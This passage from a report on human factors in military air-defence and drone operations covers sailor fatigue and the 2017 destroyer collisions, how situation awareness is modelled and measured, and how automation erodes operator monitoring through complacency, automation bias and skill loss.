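| Time in bed per night | Lapses after 14 nights |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | Little change |
| 6 hours | About as many as after one night without any sleep |
| 4 hours | About as many as after two nights without any sleep |

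Lapses increased almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. By that measure, a sailor who sleeps 5.2 hours a night builds up three extra hours of wakefulness every day, or 21 in a week. Participants' ratings of their sleepiness rose much less than their lapses, so a tired operator who reports being fine may believe it.

Recovering from lost sleep takes longer than a weekend. In another 2003 experiment, by Gregory Belenky and colleagues, people spent 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed each night for a week, then 8 hours a night for three nights. The groups that had spent 7 hours or less in bed still hadn't fully recovered.

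Very tired people sometimes fail to respond for several seconds, not just half a second. In the earlier example of the faster sea-skimming missile, the operator had only about 4 seconds to decide.

### Watches at sea

Some watch schedules on warships make regular sleep impossible. Many US Navy crews used to work five hours on watch and ten hours off, a 15-hour cycle. A sailor who starts a watch at midnight starts the next at 3 p.m. and the one after that at 6 a.m., so the time left for sleep falls at a different time each day. Nita Shattuck and Panagiotis Matsangas studied 77 sailors on this schedule in the reactor department of the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz. The sailors slept about seven hours a day on average but were still badly fatigued, because their sleep came at different times and some stretches awake lasted 20 hours or more.

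A schedule of three hours on and nine off repeats every 12 hours, so each sailor works and sleeps at the same times every day. Shattuck and Matsangas found that sailors on this schedule aboard the destroyer USS Jason Dunham did better on the psychomotor vigilance test than those who worked six hours on and six off. The study compared working crews on one ship and was not a controlled experiment, so differences in the sailors' other duties may explain part of the result.

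Two American destroyers collided with merchant ships in the summer of 2017. The USS Fitzgerald hit a container ship off Japan at about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June, and seven sailors died. The USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore at 5:24 a.m. on 21 August, and ten died. The Navy's inquiry criticised the Fitzgerald's leaders for letting the schedule before the collision tire the crew and for failing to assess the risk. The US National Transportation Safety Board also listed the Navy's poor oversight of fatigue among the contributing factors. It found that the watchkeepers on the McCain's bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24.

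Neither inquiry treated fatigue as the main cause. The Fitzgerald had to give way under the rules of navigation, and its bridge team didn't act in time. The bridge team and the combat information centre also communicated badly. On the McCain, the crew accidentally transferred steering from one console to another and thought they had lost control of the rudder. Some of the watchkeepers were on loan from a cruiser with different controls, and nobody had trained them properly on the McCain's. More sleep would not have made up for that lack of training, but tired people find it harder to work out an unfamiliar fault, and this crew had about three minutes to do so.

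The hours were not unusual for the Navy. After the collisions, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers that a 2014 Navy study had found sailors were on duty 108 hours a week. That leaves an average of less than nine hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else.

### Drone crews on shift work

Drone crews work rotating shifts because their aircraft fly around the clock. Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed US Predator crews in the 2000s and found widespread chronic fatigue. The Air Force adjusted the shifts, but a follow-up survey found no clear improvement. Rearranging shifts may do little when a unit has too few people to fill them. Predator crews on night shifts also face most of the conditions that make people miss things: rare events, a dull screen and a body clock set for sleep.

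## Situation awareness: how it is built, lost and measured

An operator who is alert, rested and looking at the right part of the screen can still misunderstand what is happening. In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, published a model that distinguishes between noticing things, understanding them and anticipating what they will do next. Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness*, traces how her two 1995 papers influenced training, error analysis and design.

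### Perception, comprehension and projection

Endsley calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. Comprehension includes working out what the facts mean for the person's goals.

Suppose an aircraft is 24 nautical miles from an airfield that a Patriot battery defends. It is approaching at 240 knots, or 4 nautical miles a minute, and descending from 9,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute. It doesn't answer IFF queries. The aircraft is an airliner with a faulty transponder. It has left its usual corridor to avoid a storm and will soon turn towards a civil airport.

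| | What the operator needs to know | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The aircraft's position, speed, altitude and descent, and the missing IFF reply | Reads the altitude of a neighbouring track and thinks the aircraft is at 2,000 feet |
| Comprehension | The storm explains the detour, and the speed and descent fit an airliner preparing to land | Knows about the storm but doesn't connect it with the detour, and suspects an attack |
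| Projection | In three minutes the aircraft will be 12 nautical miles away at 6,000 feet, still outside the corridor | Recognises an airliner but doesn't foresee that the software will label it hostile |

A clearer display might keep an operator from misreading the altitude, but it would not help one who fails to connect the storm with the detour. An operator needs to understand the software as well as aircraft to avoid the projection error, which could be fatal in automatic mode.

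Goals influence what people perceive, because operators look for information that serves their current goal. Alarms and sudden changes draw their attention to other things. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, give the example of a pilot who concentrates on dodging a missile, neglects altitude and flies into the ground. They therefore advise designers to keep an overview of the whole situation on display, and not to filter out everything that seems irrelevant to the current task.

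Comprehension and projection depend heavily on mental models, which are people's understanding of how things work. An operator who knows how airliners land can recognise a landing from a few readings and predict the aircraft's next turn. Mental models also create expectations, which speed up perception but lead people to see what they expect.

The first few pieces of information can set those expectations. In a 1996 study of Patriot officers by Leonard Adelman and colleagues, changing the order of the same information changed the officers' engagement decisions by as much as a factor of five. Endsley and Jones also describe a wrong picture that persisted in 1944, when German commanders had information about a possible landing in Normandy but still expected the invasion at Calais, partly because the Allies had invented an army corps to mislead them.

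### Which errors people report

Debra Jones and Endsley published the best-known count of situation awareness errors in 1996. They found 262 errors in 143 incidents that pilots and air traffic controllers had reported to a confidential NASA system. About 76% were errors of perception, 20% of comprehension and 3% of projection. The most common single error, at 35%, was failing to look at or notice available information. In another 13% of cases the person never had the information, and in 8% the person had known it and forgotten. Endsley had found a similar split in an earlier study of airline accidents, where 72% of 32 errors were errors of perception.

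These percentages probably understate comprehension errors. The reports are voluntary, and people can only report mistakes they eventually discovered. People also find it easier to recognise and report that they didn't see something than that they misunderstood it. Someone who misses a message cannot misinterpret it, so an early perception error can hide a poor mental model.

The mix may also differ in air defence, where identifying an aircraft is often the main difficulty. More than half of the decisions that Kaempf and colleagues collected from Aegis personnel were about what was happening. The aviation figures are a good reason for designers to check whether operators notice what is on their screens, but they do not show that misunderstanding is rare in weapons crews.

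### Rebuilding the picture after a break

Drivers can put their hands back on a steering wheel in about two seconds, but they need longer to understand the traffic. Zhenji Lu and colleagues measured this understanding in 2017 by showing 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and indicated the cars' relative speeds. They got better at placing the cars as the clips lengthened, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

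A radar console displays speed as a number, so an operator returning to it has less to work out than these participants did. But the console may not show what happened while the operator was away. A track that answered a radio warning and then went silent can look the same as one that never answered. The operator also has to find out which parts of their earlier picture are out of date, and may be less likely to check if most of it is still right.

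Someone starting a shift has no earlier picture to update. The US Federal Aviation Administration divides the handover between air traffic controllers into four steps. The incoming controller studies the displays and watches the traffic, receives a spoken briefing, and explicitly accepts responsibility. Both controllers then review the position in case something is missing. In a Patriot cabin, a similar briefing would have to cover the weapons control status, the active corridors, any faulty IFF equipment and the tracks that the crew has already tried to contact. If operators change places without a handover, the new operator has the engage switch immediately but may not know any of this.

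People can also lose situation awareness while still at the console, when automation has been doing the work. Endsley and Jones note that these operators need extra time to reorient themselves before they can diagnose a problem and take over.

### When a team sees the same screen

Endsley and Jones distinguish team situation awareness from shared situation awareness. A team has good awareness if every member has the information their own job requires. Shared awareness concerns only the information that two or more members need. In a two-seat F-15E attack aircraft, for example, the pilot and the weapons officer both need to know where the target is. The pilot also needs to know when the weapons officer releases a bomb, to get clear of the explosion. Telling everyone everything would make these facts hard to pick out from irrelevant detail.

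Two people looking at the same data will interpret it differently if they have different mental models. The drone crew and the analysts disagreed about the same video from Uruzgan. Disagreement at least gives people a reason to check. Endsley and Jones consider a wrong picture shared by two crew members the most dangerous case, because they may keep it until something outside the crew contradicts it.

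Crews who understand the work in the same way need to talk less. Kathleen Mosier and Thomas Chidester found in 1991 that better-performing aircrews communicated less often than weaker ones. However, Duffy asked in 1993 why a team should have several members if they all think alike. A crew that has trained together for months can save seconds, but its members are also more likely to make the same mistake.

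Correct information may also fail to reach the person who decides. Early research on American bomber crews found that they gave more weight to pilots' opinions, even wrong ones, and tended to neglect the navigator and the gunner even when they were right. Later studies of cockpits found that effective captains encouraged others to contribute, and stated and explained their own plans and intentions. A crew member who knows the plan can notice when information contradicts it. Effective crews also used quiet periods to discuss what they would do in an emergency.

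### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know. Researchers first analyse the operator's goals, list the information each goal requires, and turn the list into questions about perception, comprehension and projection. During a simulation, they stop the action at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask the questions. An air-defence operator might have to say which tracks have not answered an IFF query, which of them have left their corridors, and which will come within range in the next two minutes. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's records and score each question or level separately.

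The method also works with recordings. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) questioned 20 active air traffic controllers as they watched re-creations of real controllers' errors. Watching is a different task from controlling, so the answers do not show what the original controllers knew.

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined 152 studies that used SAGAT to compare conditions expected to affect awareness, such as different displays or levels of expertise. SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the method properly. She found no sign that scores merely reflect working memory, and none of 11 studies found that the pauses SAGAT requires harmed performance. But she was evaluating her own method, and the percentages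 can be read as SAGAT's sensitivity only if a real difference existed in every study. Other reviewers consider the pauses intrusive, and they make SAGAT unusable in a real battle.

### Asking questions during the task

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed by Francis Durso and colleagues, researchers question operators while the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The operator sees or hears a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. Researchers treat the delay before accepting as a measure of workload, then record the answer and how long it took. Operators get credit for knowing where to find a fact quickly, which makes sense for a console that stores far more than anyone can remember.

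In Endsley's review, SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64% of cases, and 6 of 15 studies found that it harmed performance or added to workload. Operators can also put off a question until they are less busy, so SPAM may miss the moments when they understand least. The questions can also change what the operator knows, because an operator who is asked whether any track has left its corridor is likely to look.

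### Why a confident operator can score well

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves after the task. In its short form, they rate three things from 1 to 7: how well they understood the situation (*U*), how much it demanded of their attention (*D*), and how much attention they had to give it (*S*). The score is

*SART = U − (D − S)*

Suppose two operators watch the same simulated airspace and also answer 18 yes-or-no questions during pauses. These numbers are invented.

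| | Understanding | Demand | Supply | SART score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 of 18 |
| Operator B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 15 of 18 |

Operator A missed several tracks and therefore found the session easy. Operator B noticed the difficult tracks, worked hard to identify them and was less confident afterwards. A's SART score is three times B's, but A's answers to the questions were no more accurate than guesses.

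*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which examined 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, reports that most comparisons found no significant correlation between SART scores and scores on tests of knowledge. In one study that asked people for answers and their confidence in them, those with higher SART scores tended to be more confident but less accurate.

Confidence is still worth measuring because it affects how people act when their picture of the situation is wrong. Endsley and Jones point out that people who know they have lost track usually act cautiously and look for more information, while people who are wrong but confident are likely to act boldly and persuade others to follow. Asking for a confidence rating with each answer would identify Operator A as a risk, which neither the SART score nor the number of correct answers could do alone.

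### Inferring awareness from behaviour

Researchers can also plant an event in a simulation, such as an airliner leaving its corridor, and time how long the operator takes to react. This method requires no questions and suits live exercises. But reaction time can misrepresent awareness, because an operator may notice the airliner and sensibly wait, or contact it by luck during a routine check.

Situation awareness and performance are related, but not closely enough to use one as a measure of the other. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between them. In Endsley's 1990 experiment on simulated air combat, awareness was related to success only among pilots with the skill and equipment to take advantage of it. Pilots with poor awareness did not necessarily do badly if they realised it and changed their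 behaviour.

Eye tracking shows where an operator looked but not what the operator understood. In one study, radiologists looked straight at an image of a gorilla without noticing it. Expert observers can rate a crew's behaviour, but they also have to guess what people are thinking. *Measuring Situation Awareness* identifies 38 measures and favours SAGAT as current best practice, although there is little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results when repeated. For a weapons crew, that means using SAGAT in a simulator and relying on weaker evidence during operations.

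### Predicting awareness from the body

A sensor that could detect poor awareness without questions would solve this problem. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) tested this idea on 31 people aged 20 to 38. Each performed four simulated cockpit tasks for 24 minutes while sensors recorded electrical activity (EEG) and blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and sweating. The simulation stopped 12 times for 18 yes-or-no questions.

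The researchers then built statistical models to predict the scores from the signals. They measured accuracy with Q², where 1 means the model predicts new scores perfectly and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

| | All six sensors | EEG and eye tracking only |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total score | 0.41 | 0.48 |

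The researchers got these results by making a separate prediction from each sensor and combining the predictions. A single model that used all the signals at once failed to predict comprehension, scoring 0.00. For the total score, the combined six-sensor prediction was wrong by 0.60 standard deviations on average, about a quarter less than the 0.82 for models trained on randomly shuffled scores.

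The models would probably do worse with a new operator, because the researchers trained and tested them on different trials from the same people. The scores were also averages over three consecutive trials, or about six minutes, so a warning based on them would come too late for an operator with 47 seconds to assess a missile. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may not yet be accurate enough for real-time use. Their EEG electrodes also take a long time to fit and work badly when people move.

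*Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also compared brain signals with answers to freeze questions, using EEG from 29 people and blood-oxygen measurements from 24. Samples of this size can show that a signal carries some information about awareness, but they are too small to establish a threshold below which an operator should not be allowed to authorise a shot.

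### Does "lost situation awareness" explain anything?

John Flach, an American psychologist, warned in 1995 that using situation awareness to explain errors can lead to circular reasoning. Investigators may infer from a crew's wrong response that it had lost situation awareness, then use that loss to explain the response. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and accidents, argued in 2004 that explanations based on such terms replace one label with another and are almost impossible to disprove.

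Dekker also objects that investigators judge awareness with hindsight. They know which signals turned out to matter, so they describe everything the crew missed as a loss of awareness, even though the crew's picture made sense to them at the time. Baruch Fischhoff showed this effect of hindsight in 1975 by giving people accounts of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had been told the outcome thought it had been more predictable than people who had not been told.

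Endsley replies that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. A freeze test records what people know before anyone has seen the result, and someone with good awareness can still choose badly or lack the means to act. The 2026 meta-analysis supports her because it found a moderate association between awareness and performance. If situation awareness were only another name for good performance, the association should be almost perfect.

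Her reply works for experiments but not for most accidents, because investigators have no freeze-test scores from the moments before a missile launch. The US Navy found that the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had low situation awareness when his ship shot down an American fighter in 2024, but that finding explains little by itself. Investigators can avoid circular reasoning by using evidence other than the mistake, such as recordings of the displays, logs and what people said at the time. The Uruzgan investigators could do this because they had a transcript and chat messages.

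In 2006, Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed instead that situation awareness is distributed across a whole system of people and equipment, and that nobody needs to hold all of it. In their account, team members need compatible but not identical pictures of the situation, and the system works well when information reaches whoever needs it at the right time. Researchers using this approach map who holds which information and how it passes between them.

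Endsley objects that a computer can store information but does not understand it, so awareness exists only in people's minds. She also points out that her own account of teams already allows members to know different things. Stanton's maps help trace a failure of communication whether or not their contents are called awareness, so the disagreement matters more for judging whether a person was really in control. At Uruzgan, the network contained the analysts' view that the vehicles were leaving, but the ground commander's air controller did not have it.

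## How automation weakens the person who monitors it

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder for the person who remains. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of industrial plants, but researchers on aircraft and weapons still cite her paper. Her argument matters for military decision-making because software, which can watch every track at once and doesn't get tired, looks like the obvious remedy for limited human attention.

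### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator whatever they can't work out how to automate, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases. The operator no longer gets practice from the easy ones. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic process may have become inexperienced. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation, so their loss of skill matters more.

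Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running the process by hand, and that later operators would never get that experience.

An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of how it was running. Someone who has to take over at once can act only on what they find out in seconds. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

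A fast computer can weigh more information than its operator in less time, so the operator can't verify its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if designers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it, which is why Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task".

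She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because they give operators so little practice. If a failure left only seconds to respond, she thought the response had to be automatic. In her view, if engineers couldn't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

Her argument about industrial plants applies only partly to weapons. No crew has ever intercepted a ballistic missile by hand, so automating that task takes away no manual skill. The argument applies much better to aircraft identification, which people can do themselves and may have to do when the software is wrong.

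### Four different failures

Researchers use four terms for the harm automation can do to its supervisor. They overlap, but a different thing fails in each.

| | What fails | Example in an air-defence cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-the-loop problem | The operator's current picture, so that intervention is slow or poor | Automatic mode stops, and the operator doesn't know which tracks have answered radio calls |
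| Complacency | Monitoring | The operator stops comparing the software's labels with the airspace orders |
| Automation bias | The decision, because the operator follows the machine's advice, or its silence, in place of checking other evidence | The operator accepts the label "hostile" for a track in a safe corridor |
| Skill loss | The ability to do the task unaided | After months of automatic identification, the operator can no longer do it well by hand |

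Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995 with software that helped people make navigation decisions. When the software failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. They had perceived the situation about as well as the second group but understood it less.

Evidence on skill loss partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to suffer. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures without the automation.

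Experts may also become worse at detecting things themselves. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a controlled experiment, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop.

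### When people stop checking

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the classic experiment on complacency. Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They steered with a joystick, managed the fuel by hand, and supervised automation that monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the automation missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key. The researchers had warned everyone that the automation was not completely reliable.

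For half the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they differed greatly after that. Overall, people with variable automation caught about 82% of the malfunctions the automation missed, while people with constant automation caught about 33%. The automation was equally good on average in both conditions, but at those rates person and machine together would have dealt with about 95% of all malfunctions in the variable condition and 81% in the constant one. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

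In their later account of this research, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from people giving their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it, not from an inability to monitor.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that it may be sensible to look less often at a task that seldom goes wrong, since someone with three tasks has to look away from each of them. Missing a failure shows complacency only if the person checked less often than they should have. But participants whose automation missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions did no better than those whose automation missed 2, which is hard to explain as a sensible use of attention. With only six people at each of these levels, the experiment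 could easily have failed to detect a difference.

### Following the machine against the evidence

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students flying a simulator with a warning system noticed 59% of the events the system missed, while students without the system noticed 97% of the same events.

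Professionals make these mistakes too. In a study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other indicators showed it running normally. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. About two thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined what people do just before a commission error. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system and repair its faults. Three groups had software that diagnosed each fault, and a fourth worked by hand. The software gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. While it was correct, the groups using it diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% in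 the manual group.

| What the software did | People who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Also recommended repairs | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried out the repairs once the person agreed | 5 of 14 |
| Nothing (manual group) | 1 of 14 |

The researchers had told the students to check each diagnosis. Of the 18 who followed the wrong one, 11 had opened all the readings needed to spot the error. They spent no longer on these readings than on earlier ones, while students who caught the error slowed down.

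In a second experiment, researchers stopped the simulation at that moment and asked 88 students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six hadn't checked everything, and four had opened all the readings but couldn't report them correctly. Three of those four said that a gas flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the software and followed the software anyway.

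Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing", and it resembles the case of the radiologists who looked straight at a gorilla without noticing it. It is a serious problem for any procedure that relies on a human check, because a log can record that an operator opened the right pages before approving a strike but not whether the operator took in what was on them.

### What 18 experiments found

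Researchers have asked whether the damage grows with the degree of automation, meaning how many stages of a task a machine does and how completely it does each. They usually distinguish four stages: collecting information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In Patriot, these correspond roughly to tracking an aircraft, labelling it, recommending which target to engage first, and firing.

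In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to help while it worked and to make things worse when it failed, a pattern they called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated them as tied when they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

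| Measure | Experiments | Mean correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload | 12 | −.24 |

The workload result fell just short of statistical significance, and the situation awareness result barely reached it. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four. Because the method uses ranks, the correlations measure how consistent each pattern was, not how large, so a correlation of −.34 could come from a few seconds' delay or from complete failure.

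Six of the experiments compared automation that only collected or analysed information with automation that also selected actions. In these, the correlation was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for manual performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the danger rises sharply when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. They suggested that choosing actions themselves helps people maintain their understanding of the situation, much as people remember words better when they have had to produce them.

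Some experiments with tasks similar to military work fit this explanation. In 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them, with help from an imperfect aid. When the aid was wrong, people who had received only an identification did better than those who had received a recommendation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets in a flight simulation. Participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they made the final decision to release a weapon than when that decision was automated too.

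However, the −.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, the life-support experiment with 56 students, software that recommended repairs harmed people's later manual performance no more than software that only diagnosed faults. Software that carried out the repairs did more harm, but only to how well people kept the oxygen level in range. That suggests the boundary lies between selecting an action and carrying it out, one stage later than Onnasch and colleagues placed it.

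The students followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three versions, so commission errors don't fit either boundary. Keeping a human in the loop for firing may therefore preserve some of the crew's ability to take over, but it won't necessarily protect them from a wrong label. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers who mean to support a decision often automate it by accident. If software does the analysis, the person who formally decides may become a passive supervisor.

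Letting software act unless someone objects doesn't always make people check less. Bernd Lorenz and colleagues tested this in 2002 with an earlier version of the life-support simulation. People with a veto spent more time checking diagnoses than people whose software only made recommendations. But the veto period was fixed, so they gained nothing by hurrying, whereas the other group could finish sooner by agreeing quickly.

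### The dispute over real control rooms

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four experiments used anyone else, including Cummings and Mitchell's, in which participants supervised four drones. More automation improved routine performance in one of these four experiments, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found an effect.

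Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning then tested the idea on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of their control room, with four degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the effect was large. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

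Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, and the automation itself kept working.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, so a crew could score well from general knowledge without knowing whether a particular valve was open.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.
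- There may have been too few crews to detect an effect on how they handled failures.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare good times with bad.

The objection about the valve matters most for weapons. Software that works properly may well help a crew respond to a surprise in the outside world, such as an aircraft that suddenly turns. But when the software labels a friendly aircraft "hostile", the automation itself has failed, and the nuclear experiment did not test that kind of failure. Jamieson and Skraaning are still right that students with a few hours' training are not equivalent to professionals.

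Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. Skraaning and Jamieson continued the argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), where they use three aviation incidents to show that a narrow definition of automation failure excludes events that matter in practice.

### Experiments on security and military decisions

Most studies of automation bias involve aviation, medicine or industrial control. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on a military task, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

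Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how much testing or training the adviser had supposedly had. This design shows whether advice changed a decision and whether the change improved it.

As Horowitz and Kahn predicted, reliance on AI did not rise steadily with knowledge of it. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. People with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

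The results could mean that a short introductory course on AI would make operators more prone to automation bias. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who choose to do so may differ from others in many ways.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than theirs. The researchers had good reasons to expect either this result or the opposite, because officers under pressure to act quickly might trust software too much, but the academy also teaches cadets about AI and its responsible use.

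Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military education may explain this, but timing may also explain it. The cadets took part in May 2025, whereas the public had answered by mid-2023, when tools such as ChatGPT were still new. The cadets were also volunteers from a single country, and 45% of those invited took part. Neither group had to identify real aircraft with lives at stake.

People also readily followed a machine in an experiment that Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported in 2024. Participants saw brief series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then had to say which label a particular image had carried and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their minds about two thirds of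 the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to little better than half. They could not look at the images again, so they had little except the robot's opinion to go on. An operator who can replay a video should do better.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make mistakes by ignoring machines that are right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who believed an airliner was descending towards them while their Aegis system correctly showed it climbing.

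In a 2002 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of an army base. A computer also gave an answer for each picture. At the end, the students chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the computer's. Most chose their own, even when they knew the computer had made about half as many mistakes as they had.

People are especially unwilling to use a machine after seeing it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting model make errors were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. In the life-support experiments, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust people lost after one wrong one.

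Distrust can also lead people to do the work twice. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer. Commanders who respond to automation bias by telling crews to distrust the software could cause this problem, and in a short engagement the crew may not have time for both jobs.

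### Why the last errors are the hardest to catch

Reliable software gives people little experience of its mistakes. In the second life-support experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the software fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure. Rare mistakes are also easier to miss, since people searching for rare targets miss a larger share of them. Some of the remaining errors may be hard to recognise because, as Kahn and colleagues note, AI mistakes often look plausible.

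It is less certain that detection keeps falling as reliability rises. Kahn and colleagues infer this from a 2016 review that found more automation bias when accuracy was always high than when it varied. That comparison can't separate the effect of high accuracy from that of constant accuracy. In Parasuraman's experiment, detection depended on whether reliability varied, not on how high it was. But in 2007 Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo tested more reliable automation and found that people monitored it less well as its reliability increased.

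If detection does fall, better software can make a system safer and human supervision less useful at the same time. These figures are illustrative:

| In 1,000 recommendations | Software right 90% of the time | Software right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10 |
| Share the operator catches | 80% | 30% |
| Errors the operator stops | 80 | 3 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 7 |

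Fewer errors get through with the better software, and this would be true even if the operator caught none of them. But if a government approved the system because a human checks every recommendation, it would be relying on someone who catches 3 errors in 10.

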